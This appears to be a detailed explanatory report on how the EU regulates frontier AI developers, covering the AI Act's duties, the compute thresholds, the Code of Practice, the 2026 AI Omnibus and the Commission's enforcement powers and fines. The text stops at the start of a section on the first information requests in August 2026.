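# European Government Responses to Frontier AI and Their Divergence from US and UK Approaches

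## Who governs AI in Europe and what counts as frontier AI

Frontier AI is a policymakers' term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each is a very large neural network that a company trains on enormous amounts of text, images and other data. It can then write, program, translate or carry out tasks on a computer without separate training for each. A model that led the field two years ago is usually an ordinary product by now.

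Few companies build these models, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Amazon; DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the best known in China. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral AI, a French company founded in 2023. In July 2025 the EU published its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show that they meet their legal duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that stayed out. European governments are therefore writing rules mainly for companies that have their headquarters, and most of their researchers, on other continents. These governments have little direct control over the laboratories,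 but they do control access to a market of about 450 million people.

European policy on these companies is mostly EU policy. Its central law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. An EU "regulation" directly binds people and companies in all 27 member states, without national parliaments having to turn it into domestic law.

### What the AI Act regulates

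The AI Act has no category called frontier AI. Its nearest equivalent is the class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which carry extra safety duties. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, the official list of the Act's definitions, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the bar rises whenever the best models improve. In practice, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

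The wider class is the general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model, which displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission has issued guidelines with a rule of thumb. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) typically takes about that much computation, and such a model is small by present standards. The rule has exceptions, since a model can be too narrow despite exceeding the threshold, or general enough despite falling below it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively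 interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its own enforcement on them in the meantime.

Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether free or for payment. A business that adapts someone else's model does not usually become a provider. The Commission treats it as one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and even then the business has to document only its changes.

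"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission reads this broadly to include offering the model as a download or cloud service, building it into an app, or opening an API through which other companies' software can send requests to it. Using a model only internally may also count, if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties apply if such a model is later placed on the market.

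Most of a provider's duties start with this event, and the provider chooses when it happens. A developer that finds European rules too burdensome or too uncertain can release its model elsewhere first, or not release it in Europe at all.

### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, amend and adopt it. The most recent example is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026. National governments thus vote on the law's contents through the Council, but they have a much smaller role in enforcing it for frontier models, because the Commission has exclusive power to supervise providers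 of GPAI models.

The Commission exercises that power through its AI Office. The Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, and treats every mention of it as a mention of the Commission. The same institution can therefore fine an American developer, propose EU laws and negotiate the EU's trade agreements with Washington. A national data protection authority, by contrast, is independent of its government.

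Who supervises an AI product depends on whether it is a model or a system. A system is what people use, and it consists of a model and other components, such as an interface. The European Commission counts AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, as systems because they typically contain a GPAI model and have some form of interface.

OpenAI builds ChatGPT by adding a chat window, web search and other features to one of its language models. If a recruitment firm in Madrid pays for access to the same model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, there are two systems built on one model. The Commission supervises OpenAI as provider of the model, while a Spanish authority supervises the firm as provider of the ranking tool. The firm has its own duties even though it trained no model. If OpenAI fails to give it the technical information it needs, the firm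 can lodge a complaint with the AI Office, a right highlighted in legal publisher Mondaq's guide to the new enforcement powers.

ChatGPT is also a system, so under the general rule a national authority would supervise it. The AI Omnibus assigns it to the AI Office instead, on two separate grounds: the same company developed both the model and the system, and ChatGPT now counts as a "very large online search engine" under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The legislators said that, for coherence, they wanted one supervisor to oversee both a model and the products its developer makes from it.

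This central power covers the developer but not the developer's customers, so an employer who uses ChatGPT to rank applicants still answers to a national authority for that use. National authorities also supervise several sensitive fields, even where one company has built both the model and the system. These include products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices; systems for critical infrastructure or the courts; and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office's control, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will. The AI Office must notify the national authority before it restricts a system on that country's market or withdraws it.

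National data protection authorities, rather than a central office, enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people. AI developers handle such information both in training data and in users' conversations. Christoph describes GDPR enforcement as fragmented and slow, with 27 authorities, some of which critics have called under-resourced and inconsistent. He regards the AI Act's central model as a way around the problem. That seems right for consistency, but central enforcement also puts the whole burden on one office, and Christoph himself describes the unit responsible for the most capable models as small. Data protection authorities also continue to supervise AI alongside the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox, in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026), reported in December that Ireland's Data Protection Commission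 had published findings from its own supervision of AI. The Irish authority matters more than the country's size would suggest, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

Two further laws affect AI products, and the Commission leads enforcement of both against the largest companies. The Digital Services Act requires online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, undergo independent audits and share data with regulators and researchers. The Digital Markets Act requires "gatekeepers", the large platforms through which businesses reach their customers, to keep their markets open to competitors.

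The Commission applied both the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act to AI in the summer of 2026. On 31 August it designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated. OpenAI had disclosed about 159 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function alone (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The company has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*), and an Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, assists with the supervision. Six weeks earlier, the Commission had used the Digital Markets Act to order Google to give rival AI assistants access to Android functions that Google's own assistant already uses, and to share search data with other search engines, including chatbots that offer search (European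 Commission, 2026, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*).

A single product can therefore fall under several laws, and even the Commission cannot freely use information gathered under one to enforce another. Under the AI Omnibus, officials who obtain information about ChatGPT through the Digital Services Act may use it to enforce the AI Act only if OpenAI agrees, and vice versa.

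### Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Three European countries outside the EU come up often in discussions of AI policy, and each has a different legal relationship with it.

Norway is the closest. With Iceland and Liechtenstein, it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's internal market to the three countries. An EU law on that market takes effect there only after a joint committee has added it to the EEA Agreement. In a memorandum of December 2024, available in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, the responsible Norwegian ministry concluded that the AI Act belongs in the agreement and that Norway should adopt it quickly to avoid a mismatch with its neighbours. But the Act gives the Commission sole power over GPAI models, and Norway is not a member of the body to which the Commission answers, so the ministry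 thought that the joint committee would have to adapt those articles and the Norwegian parliament would have to consent. The Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* records that the minister for digitalisation later announced a national AI law to apply from late summer 2026. By February 2026 there was still no start date, according to MojaNorwegia's report on how Norwegian universities were preparing, *Zmiana funkcjonowania norweskich uczelni. Do gry wkracza UE i sztuczna inteligencja* (2026).

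The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, and the AI Act is not part of its domestic law. The two remain most closely tied in data protection. The Commission formally recognises that British law protects personal data adequately, so data can move from the EU to Britain without special safeguards, though the EU can withdraw this recognition on its own. The Commission amended the decision in December 2025, and the EEA Joint Committee (2026) extended the amendment to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein the following April.

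Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the EEA. It deals with the EU through bilateral agreements and writes its own rules on AI.

The AI Act still applies to British and Swiss companies that place a GPAI model on the EU market, because it covers any company that does so, wherever it is based. The amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps this wording. A provider based outside the EU, whether in London, Zurich or San Francisco, must normally appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The Act generally does not apply to non-EU providers that sell only in their home market.

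The EU has strong central powers over companies that are mostly based elsewhere, and those powers take effect mainly when a company brings a model to Europe. Will European policy become stricter or looser? How far can it diverge from the policies of the United States, where most of the developers are, and the United Kingdom, which now sets its own? If the three do diverge, how will that affect which models Europeans can use and where laboratories do their research?

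## How the European response has changed since 2021

Whether European policy is becoming stricter or looser depends on which part of it one measures. A legislature can pass a demanding law and then postpone it, and an authority can hold wide powers without the staff to use them. A policy trajectory is the direction in which policy moves over time. For frontier AI it has five measures, which can move separately:

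- Duties on paper: what the law will require once all of it applies.
- Dates of application: when each duty begins to bind.
- Enforcement: the orders, investigations and fines that authorities bring, and their power to bring them.
- Official capacity: the supervisors' offices, staff and technical expertise.
- Public investment: the money that governments spend on AI or help to raise for it.

Investment is not a form of strictness, but European institutions have presented rules and money as one package from the start.

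### A law about uses of AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) targets the risks of "specific uses of AI", which it sorts into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The draft would ban a few practices, such as "social scoring" of citizens by governments. High-risk uses would stay legal, but with duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the draft, gives examples of high-risk uses, including scoring exams, checking travel documents and robot-assisted surgery. Most AI would carry no new duties.

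Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the level of risk depended on what the software was for. A program that grades text would be high-risk when it marked exams, but not when it filtered spam. National authorities would supervise the rules, and a European board would coordinate their work. The proposal did not include a central office to oversee developers. On the same day, the Commission also proposed a plan with member states to increase investment in AI. The Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) presents this plan as the other half of the policy.

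OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while ministers in the Council were settling their amendments to the draft AI Act. The 2021 draft classified AI systems by purpose. The model behind ChatGPT has no single purpose, so the draft had no obvious place for the company that trained it. Under the draft, a recruitment firm that used the model to rank job applicants would have had extensive duties, but OpenAI would have had none for the model itself.

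### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR to act against ChatGPT before the EU had any AI law. On 30 March 2023, after press reports of a data breach at ChatGPT, the Garante temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company switched the service off there. OpenAI offered to cooperate, and on 11 April the authority suspended the ban on certain conditions. *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a note from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that OpenAI promised to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give people across the EU a form for refusing the use of their data in training. ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of April.

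The investigation continued for another year and a half. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and it published the decision on 20 December (Chiara, 2025). It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach, had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it began, had not informed people adequately and had no system for checking users' ages. The Garante also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

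The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. By then the Garante had removed its decision imposing the fine from its website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The court annulled the fine because the wrong authority had imposed it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles personal data across several EU countries answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened proceedings to impose sanctions. The Garante sent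 only the continuing infringements to the Irish authority and argued that it could still punish those already complete by that date. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, the body through which national authorities coordinate, concluded that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already taken its final decision. The Garante took its decision more than eight months after the Irish authority became the lead.

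PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, so the judgment does not settle whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training ChatGPT on personal data. The Garante collected nothing from the fine, but its 2023 emergency order changed ChatGPT within a month, so counting fines would miss most of what it achieved. The case also shows that a developer can change its data protection supervisor mid-investigation by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. Providers of GPAI models cannot do this under the AI Act, because the Commission supervises them all.

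### The dispute over foundation models

ChatGPT also changed the draft AI Act. On 11 May 2023, two European Parliament committees voted 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, for separate rules on what the Parliament's *AI Act* press release called "general-purpose AI and foundation models like GPT". "Foundation model" was then the usual name for what the law now calls a GPAI model. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* (2023) described these rules as perhaps the most significant change from the Commission and Council drafts.

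Parliament's text would require developers to assess and reduce possible risks and register their models in an EU database before releasing them (Linklaters, *EU's AI Act moves to the final stage of adoption*). The full Parliament approved this position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Mondaq, *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*). This was the first time a European legislature had voted to regulate a model's developer regardless of how the model was used.

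Parliament, the Council and the Commission then began "trilogues", the closed negotiations in which they settle a final text. The talks broke down in November, when members of Parliament walked out of a meeting after member states asked to exempt foundation models, as IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* reports. On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

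The mandatory part was small. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing a model's size, intended use and limits, along with the results of tests for bias and security. A new European body could draw up guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. Governments could introduce them only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period without correcting the problem, and only after a further study of the failures and how to address them. The three governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", meaning stricter duties for some foundation models than for others.

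They argued mainly that the risks lie in how AI is applied and not in the technology, which had been the logic of the 2021 proposal. Fifteen industry associations, led by the technology trade group CCIA Europe, made the same case to the negotiators. The argument is reasonable for software with one purpose but weaker for a general-purpose model, because a flaw in the model can pass into every product that uses it. Rules on applications alone would have put the burden on the companies least able to carry it, such as a recruitment firm that can neither inspect the model's training data nor retrain it.

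Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, published as the paper circulated, called the three countries' position a U-turn and said a compromise was becoming less likely. Negotiators reached one within three weeks. The decisive trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December, and they resolved the question of foundation models during its first 22 hours. Agence Europe later concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

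The result was something of a compromise. All developers of foundation models would have to document them, respect copyright and be open about their training data, but the stricter regime would cover only "high-impact" models. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* credits this arrangement with ending the impasse. Parliament won binding duties but gave up on imposing the full set on every developer. France, Germany and Italy failed to prevent either binding duties or tiers. Even so, the law as it took effect resembles their paper in two ways: developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply, and the Commission could not fine them for the first year.

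The political agreement of 9 December also provided for a European AI Office to oversee the new rules, according to the law firm Orrick (2023). The 2021 draft had relied on national authorities. The rules on general-purpose AI would also apply earlier than most of the Act, twelve months after entry into force rather than two years, according to the Norwegian law firm Wikborg Rein.

### Entry into force and the turn to competitiveness

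The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but none of its obligations applied until 2 February 2025, when the bans and a duty to train staff in the use of AI took effect. Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models followed on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those duties was due to begin on 2 August 2026, along with the rules for most high-risk uses. The rules for high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices were due to apply in August 2027.

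By the time the first of these dates arrived, European leaders had changed their priorities. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the change to October 2024, when heads of government told the EU institutions to act on two reports by former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta about Europe's economic weakness. In November they met in Budapest and called for a "simplification revolution" to reduce the burden of regulation. From February 2025 the Commission proposed ten "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws, in fields from sustainability and defence to food safety.

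The tone of AI policy also changed. In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies in Paris. There, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, much of it from private investors. Public investment now received most of the attention, although it had changed the least of the five measures since 2021.

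The Act stayed on its timetable even as European leaders talked about simplification more than at any time since it was first drafted. The EU published the Code of Practice in July 2025, and the duties on GPAI models began to apply a few weeks later. These were the first binding duties on frontier developers under the Act, but the EU could not fine developers for breaching them until August 2026.

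### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It said the main reason was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late. Negotiators had to finish before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise begin, and they reached agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. There were nearly twice as many abstentions as in the June 2023 vote.

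The Council completed the regulation's adoption on 29 June (Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026)). The regulation was signed on 8 July, the date in its official title, and was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it moved.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus did not change the duties on GPAI models or the date from which the Commission could enforce them, 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley lists both among the obligations that kept their original schedule.

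The postponement will have effects beyond 2027, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. EU legislators clarified that if a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before that date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Frequently redesigned software will lose the exemption sooner, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

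Parliament and the Council accepted the delay but reversed or narrowed several of the Commission's other proposals. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a Spanish law firm's comparison of the successive drafts, makes it possible to follow the changes:

- The Commission wanted a flexible start for the high-risk duties, six or twelve months after it had confirmed that standards were ready. The legislators chose fixed dates.
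- The Commission wanted to remove the duty on companies to make their staff competent in AI. The legislators kept a weaker version, under which companies must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any level of knowledge.
- The Commission proposed giving generative AI systems already on the market six more months to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. The final text gave them four, until 2 December 2026.
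- The Commission proposed to let companies process sensitive personal data when "necessary" to correct bias in AI. The legislators required strict necessity.

After a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, they also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which the Commission had not proposed. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

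The Omnibus simplified the rules for smaller companies, which received lighter documentation duties, and for makers of machinery, most of whose AI duties will now come from a separate machinery law. It gave the AI Office, which now supervises ChatGPT and similar systems, more work and detailed powers of investigation. The preamble says that the Commission should give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. It specifies neither the number of posts nor a budget, leaving both to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

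### Whether Europe is retreating or cracking down

In the summer of 2026, commentators on European AI policy tended to say either that Europe was retreating from its own law or that it was cracking down on American technology companies. Those who saw a retreat could cite the postponement that took effect on 27 July, and those who saw a crackdown could cite the start of enforcement on 2 August.

| Phase | Duties on paper | Dates of application | Enforcement | Official capacity | Public investment |
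|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: proposal | Drafted for uses of AI | – | – | National supervision planned | Joint plan with member states |
| 2023: Italian order | – | – | Temporary ban on ChatGPT; later fine annulled | – | – |
| 2023: foundation models | Extended to developers of models | Model duties set to start early | – | AI Office agreed | – |
| 2024: entry into force | Became law | Staggered to August 2027 | – | AI Office began work | – |
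| 2025: competitiveness | Code of Practice added | Bans and model duties began | No fines yet possible for model duties | – | €200 billion target |
| 2026: AI Omnibus | Some eased, new bans added | High-risk duties postponed | Fines possible for model duties | More tasks, no fixed budget | – |

The change to the EU's rules on uses of AI can fairly be called a retreat. Employers, banks, schools, police forces and manufacturers gained time to comply, as did the companies that sell AI to them, and some products will be exempt from the high-risk duties as long as their design doesn't change. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm in 2027 will lack protections that the EU had promised for August 2026. Most of the organisations that gained time are European, and many are small. For them, National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) goes a little far in calling the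 Omnibus "far from a regulatory pause", though it is right that the transparency rules and the bans continued.

From 2 August the AI Office could demand technical documents from the developers of frontier models, evaluate their models, order changes and impose fines. As these powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, warned that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Her warning is compatible with the Commission's proposal of the postponement, which mostly helps the users of AI, while the enforcement is aimed at the companies that build the models. However, OpenAI and Google also gained four months to mark the output of their existing systems, and any large developer would benefit from the delay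 if it sold a high-risk system.

"Crackdown" is too strong a word for the start of enforcement in August 2026. Legislators had set the date two years earlier, when they adopted the AI Act, so enforcement began without a new decision. In 2026 they kept that date while postponing others, which is better evidence of their intentions than the start of enforcement itself. The Commission began by putting questions to developers, and by early December it had not fined any of them under the AI Act. How quickly it can go further will depend partly on how many staff the AI Office has, and the Omnibus did not set a number.

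## What EU law requires of frontier developers and how it is enforced

The AI Act gives every provider of a GPAI model four main duties, and most of them concern documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
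- give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting notices by which authors and publishers reserve their rights;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

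Of these documents, the Act requires developers to publish only the training summary. A developer that releases its model's parameters under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

Providers of models that reached the EU market before the duties began in August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company may therefore have to provide documents for its newest model but have no duties yet for one it released two years earlier. The later deadline matters less because developers replace their leading models every few months.

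### Which models carry the extra safety duties

Article 51, reprinted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, because computation is much easier to measure than capability.

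Engineers commonly estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training data, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

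6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is more than three times the threshold. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 series, released in 2024, had roughly this many parameters and this much training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With that amount of data, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula.

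The training-compute threshold is a rough measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so a new model below the threshold can outperform an older one above it. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers, although many models can solve harder problems when given more time. It doesn't reflect how many people use a model, or whether the model can browse the web and run programs. A model that was among the best in 2024 will also stay above a fixed threshold long after other models have overtaken it.

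The Act provides ways to correct both errors. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include tested capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. The model's level of autonomy also counts. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when technical progress makes it necessary.

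According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. A company that has planned a large training run can usually calculate in advance whether the model will cross the threshold. The duties continue to apply while a provider disputes the classification. They end when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts its arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and needs new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it current.

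### The safety duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those from the model's development. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Finally, it must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack.

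Each of these duties takes up a sentence or two in the Act, which leaves a safety team with little idea of how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)). The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and asks them to work through a sequence:

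1. **Write a framework.** The company sets out how it will assess and control risks, and defines in advance the levels of capability that would call for stronger safeguards. It gives this document to the AI Office.
2. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must look for others as well.
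3. **Analyse each risk.** The company tests the model, studies how harm could come about and estimates its likelihood and severity. Independent outside evaluators normally take part.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The company compares its results with the levels in its framework and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, or hold the model back.
5. **Protect the model.** Some safeguards limit what the model will do for users. Others protect its parameters from thieves, including the company's own employees.
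6. **Report to the AI Office.** A "model report" sets out the tests, the results and the reasons for releasing the model. The company updates it as the model or the evidence changes.
7. **Watch for incidents after release.** Deadlines for a first report depend on the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to five for a serious cybersecurity breach and longer for some other harms.

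The chapter also covers AI agents. The European Commission cites measures in it that require providers to consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents.

Much of this resembles the safety policies the leading American developers had already written for themselves. The main difference is that a public authority receives the documents and can ask about them. But the company still makes the judgement in step four, using levels it chose.

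Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign the Code at all. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, gives the same account but calls xAI "X".

Companies have the same duties whether or not they sign the Code; signing affects only how they show that they comply. Meta has to convince the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", as does xAI on copyright and transparency. Following an official European technical standard would give a provider stronger protection than signing, because providers that follow such a standard are legally presumed to meet their duties to the extent that the standard covers them. The Code is meant to be used until a standard exists.

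Signing the Code has smaller advantages too. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust, while companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information, Christoph notes. The Commission must also take account of commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. For the first year, until August 2026, it treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

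### From information requests to withdrawal

The Commission's powers over model providers become more severe with each article. It can usually hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before using them.

The European Commission can request the documents that providers must keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance, according to its *Article 91* page. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

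The European Commission can test a company's model as well as review its documents. Its *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation: the information already gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks. The office must first consult the European AI Board, where member states are represented. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

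A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, makes this access very broad. The version in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) includes access to the model's weights (the bulk of its parameters) and to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may ask for all the access the company's own staff have, and more. The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This is useful in a safety test because a company that could see the questions might train its model to pass them. To protect the companies, experts must keep trade secrets confidential, and the Commission must consider any contracts the experts had with AI providers in at least the previous twelve months.

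**Corrective measures.** Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can "request" that a provider take steps to comply with its documentation and representation duties, take steps to reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can fine a provider that fails to comply with a request. A request to reduce a systemic risk must rest on an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so this power depends on the AI Office's ability to test models. Withdrawal does not require such an evaluation, although every measure must be "necessary and appropriate".

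A company can avoid an order by offering commitments during the dialogue. The Commission may then make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition cases.

The August regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens proceedings. In urgent cases, such as a threat of serious harm to health, it can order interim measures on prima facie evidence of a breach, in particular to keep a model off the market. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a provider might challenge such an order in court. Withdrawal is also much less effective for models whose weights have been published. OpenAI can switch off European access to a model that runs on its own servers, but a developer cannot delete weights that people have already downloaded.

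### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
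| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The €15 million could exceed a start-up's annual turnover.

Article 101 caps fines for model providers at 3% of turnover for any breach, including ignoring a request for information or refusing access. Some press reports mistakenly give the ceiling as 7%, but that figure applies to prohibited uses of AI, where the maximum is €35 million or 7% of turnover (Sorena, *EU AI Act Enforcement*). Christoph wrongly gives a 1% ceiling for ignoring information requests or refusing access. The 1% tier covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI products.

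The Commission can fine a developer only if it acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to act. Each formal step it takes, such as a request for information, restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

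### The first requests, August 2026

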